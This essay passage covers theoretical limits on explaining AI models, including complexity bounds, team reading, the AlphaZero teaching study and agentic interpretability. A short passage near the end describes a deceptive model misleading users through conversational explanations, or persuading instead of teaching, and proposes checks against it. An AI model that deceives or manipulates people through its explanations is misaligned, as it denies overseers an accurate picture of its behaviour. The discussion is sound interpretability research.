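Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system assigns to the right output. Log-perplexity is −log Q(Y|X), and it is lower for a better system. A probability of 1/2 gives a log-perplexity of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits.

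Suzuki and Wang count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. The explanation's length in bits is ℓ.

C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. It is tiny if the task is to copy the input, however long the input is. If the right output is a long string of digits that has no pattern and can't be worked out from the input, the program has to contain the digits. The term c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output.

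The proof turns an explanation into a program. Someone who has the input and a complete explanation can work out the probability of every output. They can then assign shorter codes to more likely outputs, so that the correct output, Y, has a code of about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces Y from X, and by definition no such program can be shorter than C(Y|X). The extra term, 2 log(ℓ + 1), covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

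Suppose the shortest program for a right answer has 10,000 bits, and the system's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. If we ignore c, the explanation must have at least 7,974 bits, or about 1,140 characters. A much worse system, with a log-perplexity of 9,000 bits, could have an explanation of only 980 bits, or 140 characters. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma, because a system can't perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

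Suzuki and Wang consider interpretability too hard to define directly, so the theorem is stated in terms of length. They argue that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, because people can read and remember only so much. A short explanation may still be baffling, but an impossibility proof only has to show that one necessary condition fails.

An obvious objection is that some long explanations are easy to understand, such as the digits 01 repeated a million times, which fill hundreds of pages. Suzuki and Wang reply that a one-line program can print those digits, so a short explanation exists. This answers the objection, but a short explanation can still be hard to understand. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a three-line program can take a billion steps, so a person could read it in seconds and still be unable to work out what it does.

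### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody can calculate the complexity term for a realistic task. Suzuki and Wang concede this and rely instead on the hypothesis that no short program could do what large language models do. Their evidence is that computers wrote poor text until such models arrived. That makes the hypothesis plausible, but people's failure to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

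The bound for a single input is also weaker than it might seem from the reading figures. A program can always contain the answer, so C(Y|X) can't be much larger than the answer's length. If the bank's model outputs only "lend" or "refuse", the answer is one bit long, and the theorem allows a very short and completely faithful explanation of each decision. For a chatbot's answer of 250 words, the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation is at most about 250 words.

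We can get a stronger bound for the whole model by treating many questions as one long input. Suppose a chatbot always gives the right birth dates for a million people. Each date within a known century takes about 15 bits, and the dates have no pattern, so the shortest program for all the answers is about 15 million bits long. Any complete explanation of the chatbot must be about as long and would take 33 hours to read.

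But most people who want to understand this chatbot would be satisfied with the sentence "It has memorised the birth dates of a million people." That is true, but not completely faithful, because nobody could work out a particular date from it. Complete faithfulness is such a strict standard that an explanation also fails it by giving the probability of an output as 70.00% when it is 70.01%.

The theorem therefore allows partial and approximate explanations, which Suzuki and Wang recommend. They want researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations of AI are never completely faithful. That assumption is too sweeping for simple tasks, since a complete explanation of the bank's thirty-attribute scorecard would fit on a page. For complex models, the more useful question is how inaccurate a short explanation has to be,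 which Suzuki and Wang leave to later work.

### How wrong must a simpler explanation be?

Rao (2025) takes a similar approach in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats both the model f and its explanation g as functions, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity is at most k, which is supposed to represent human cognitive capacity, but Rao gives no value for k.

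Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's short program would also compute the model. This is a formal version of Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary.

The size of the disagreement matters more to a reader than its existence. Rao's bound is

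worst error of g ≥ smallest possible change to any one output of f

If the bank's model gives scores in whole points, the smallest possible change is one point. Thirty yes-or-no attributes allow about 1.07 billion possible applicants, and an explanation that was wrong about just one of them, by one point, would satisfy the bound. Few readers would mind an error that small. If scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, the bound falls to zero.

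Rao then argues that no regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. This argument requires the error to become substantial as models grow more complex. But the bound depends only on the smallest step between outputs, which stays at one point however complex the bank's model becomes. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that large errors are unavoidable for any model, though they may well be for some.

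Short explanations may also work better than the worst case suggests. Rao shows that for a model whose output changes smoothly, the complexity of an accurate explanation depends on how real cases vary. If each applicant has 1,000 recorded attributes that vary together in about ten independent ways, the complexity depends on a number closer to ten than to 1,000.

An explanation can also be limited to cases like the reader's own. If no small change to an application moves its score by more than a point, then "the score is about 580" is short and accurate for all similar applications. But it is useless to an applicant who wants to know how to reach 600. Rao therefore suggests that a legal requirement should specify its purpose, the inputs that matter, the error it allows and the acceptable kinds of explanation. For example, a regulator could require a points table that predicts the model's score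 to within five points for everyone who scores between 560 and 640. Both the bank and the regulator could check whether a table met that requirement.

### How much can prior knowledge shorten an explanation?

An explanation's length in bits differs from the number of chunks a reader has to hold in mind, which depends on what is already familiar to the reader. Prior knowledge enters Suzuki and Wang's theorem through the fixed program that interprets the explanation. This program can contain any amount of information, and the constant c allows for its length. If it contained the whole model, the explanation could be a single character that selects which model to run.

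People can shorten explanations in the same way, but they have to learn the information first. Suppose the bank defines 1,000 types of customer, each with a description of 500 bits, or about 15 words. Picking one type out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits, so an officer who knows them all saves 490 bits whenever a report uses a type's name. Learning the descriptions takes 500,000 bits of reading, and the savings make up for that after about 1,020 uses. At twenty files a day, that is less than three months of work. An applicant who reads only one letter would never save enough reading to make up for learning the types.

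Expertise of this kind can make a model's individual decisions much easier to explain, but it contains little information compared with a language model. If an expert knows 10,000 patterns, the estimate given earlier for a chess expert, and each contains 500 bits, the total is 5 million bits, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the weights in Suzuki and Wang's small model. The patterns also have to match the ones the model uses for the expertise to help.

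### More time, more people and better tools

A bank could get past the limit of one person's reading speed by hiring more people, but each of them would probably learn nothing about what the model does. A thousand readers working eight hours a day could read 56 billion bits in about 15 days, with each reading 7 million numbers.

Dividing the reading among several people works better when they can understand the parts separately. Sarkar calculates that fifty people, spending 30 seconds on each picture, could check the labels on all 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a data set for training image classifiers, in nearly 300 days. Each label is right or wrong regardless of the others, so the team could combine its results to judge the whole data set. Other data sets are too large even for a team to check. A thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language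 model from 2020. People also don't always do feasible checks. ImageNet contained racist and homophobic labels for years before researchers looked for them.

A network's weights affect one another, so readers would have to combine their findings. If each of a thousand readers had to discuss their findings with every other reader, they would need 499,500 conversations. Organisations usually avoid this by having specialists write summaries for a manager, who understands the summaries and trusts the specialists for the rest.

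Humphreys's definition of opacity refers to an agent, and a team can be an agent. If the bank's audit team can reliably predict the model's output for new applications within a week, the model is interpretable to the team, even if no member could do this alone. That may be enough to find and repair faults, but it is less useful to a judge deciding an appeal or to the applicant.

Tools reduce how much of an explanation anyone has to read. Software can display only the rules that apply to the file an officer is reviewing. An auditor can rerun the model with one attribute changed. Rerunning works for a model of any size, so a person can get faithful answers to single questions about a model that nobody could understand as a whole.

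The auditor still has to think of the question to ask. If the model penalises some unexpected combination, such as a short credit history and an apartment number, an auditor who tests one attribute at a time may miss it. A program could search through the combinations, but people would then have to trust the search, just as they have to trust AI readers.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

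Unlike more time or better tools, teaching can change what the reader knows. It can give a person new chunks, perhaps including some that no person had before. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that seemed new to people and that another AI player could learn from examples. They then turned positions that illustrated each concept into puzzles whose correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

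Four grandmasters took part, in three phases. They solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

The average rose from 24% to about 47%. But each grandmaster had only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three phases. If the phases were equal in size, the gains come to about five, three, two and one puzzles. All four received the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or a general feel for the moves AlphaZero prefers. Schut and colleagues also describe one case in which the learning failed.

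The final phase was a kind of forward simulation, since the grandmasters had to find the move AlphaZero would choose. They improved even though they had read no description of the network, and they seem to have learned something from the examples that they could apply to new positions. This counts against the view that everything a superhuman system knows must be beyond people.

The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected teachable concepts. The grandmasters were among the people best prepared to understand the lessons, yet afterward they still missed more than half of the puzzles on average. Less experienced players might need years of study before they could learn anything from the same examples.

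### Language models that teach their users

A good teacher adjusts a lesson to the student, which a fixed set of puzzles can't do. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should do this when they explain themselves. (Their first author, Been Kim, also worked on the AlphaZero study and wrote the 2017 definition of interpretability with Doshi-Velez.)

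In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it through conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and uses this to choose what to explain next. For instance, if the person has never heard of gravitational waves, the model can explain them before using the concept in an explanation.

Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge tutoring a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. The model could invent a name for a new concept, set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. The model and the player could then use the name to discuss the concept without describing it each time. New named concepts slowed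 people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments, but a tutor would have time to make a concept familiar before using it.

The proposal contains examples but no experiment, and Kim and colleagues expect testing to be difficult. Each conversation depends on the person's replies, so two people rarely receive the same explanation. A conversation also doesn't produce a single document that others can inspect as they would a decision tree. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary, which the user could check and improve.

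The method depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues' most serious warning is that the method could miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead its user, because it favours conversation over completeness. They therefore think methods that examine a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also warn that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

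This risk is greater in a conversation than with a static explanation. A model with information about what a loan officer finds convincing could use it to teach the officer or only to persuade them. The officer might then feel well informed but understand no more than before. Sarkar raises a related possibility, that a recommendation system might learn to adapt its explanations to keep people using it.

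As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question the model while altering its internal components, and ask it to explain the effects. They compare this to surgery on a patient who is awake. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes the researchers could observe. A simpler check is to test the user on cases the model didn't choose. If the officer can't predict what the model does with those cases, the lesson has failed, whatever the reason.

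### Do large networks resist short descriptions?

Sceptics doubt that better teaching can keep up with larger models. Sarkar describes an explanation as compression that loses detail. Too much information overwhelms people, so explanations can't grow in step with models. A 250-word explanation has about 8,000 bits, or one for every 7 million bits in the small language model. If the model were ten times as large, the same explanation would have one bit for every 70 million. Pictures may convey more than text for the same effort, but they too must leave out more as models grow.

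Knowing how each part works may not help either. Sarkar compares networks to three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Newton's equations describe the forces exactly, but they have no general solution, so physicists have to calculate the motion step by step. A network might likewise follow simple rules at every weight, yet have no account of its overall behaviour shorter than the calculation itself.

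Some evidence from chess supports the sceptics. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Guessing would give 50% for a concept present in half of all positions. The network's best play may therefore depend on ideas that chess players have no words for.

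But the experiment looked for concepts that people already have. It didn't test whether people could learn the network's own concepts, and the grandmasters' scores suggest that experts can learn at least a few.

A better general reply is that a description at the right level can leave out nearly all the detail and still be accurate. Sarkar's example is the flow of liquids and gases. Engineers predict it with equations that ignore individual molecules, although a bucket of water contains far more molecules than any network has weights. The number of parts therefore doesn't determine how long a useful description must be. People also explain one another's behaviour without examining any neurons. A manager whose employee is late usually needs to know only that the bus was cancelled.

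The equations for water work because the differences between molecules mostly average out, but nobody knows how far this is true of a network's weights, which weakens the comparison. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *DifFRACT*'s graphs were still large after pruning, while *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* suggests that training networks to be sparse can make them easier to describe, though this takes far more computing power.

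The reply is also stronger for some readers than for others. A loan officer can manage with a description that holds for most customers, but a safety inspector may have to rule out a failure that happens once in ten million cases. A short description can be right about all the other cases and still omit that failure.
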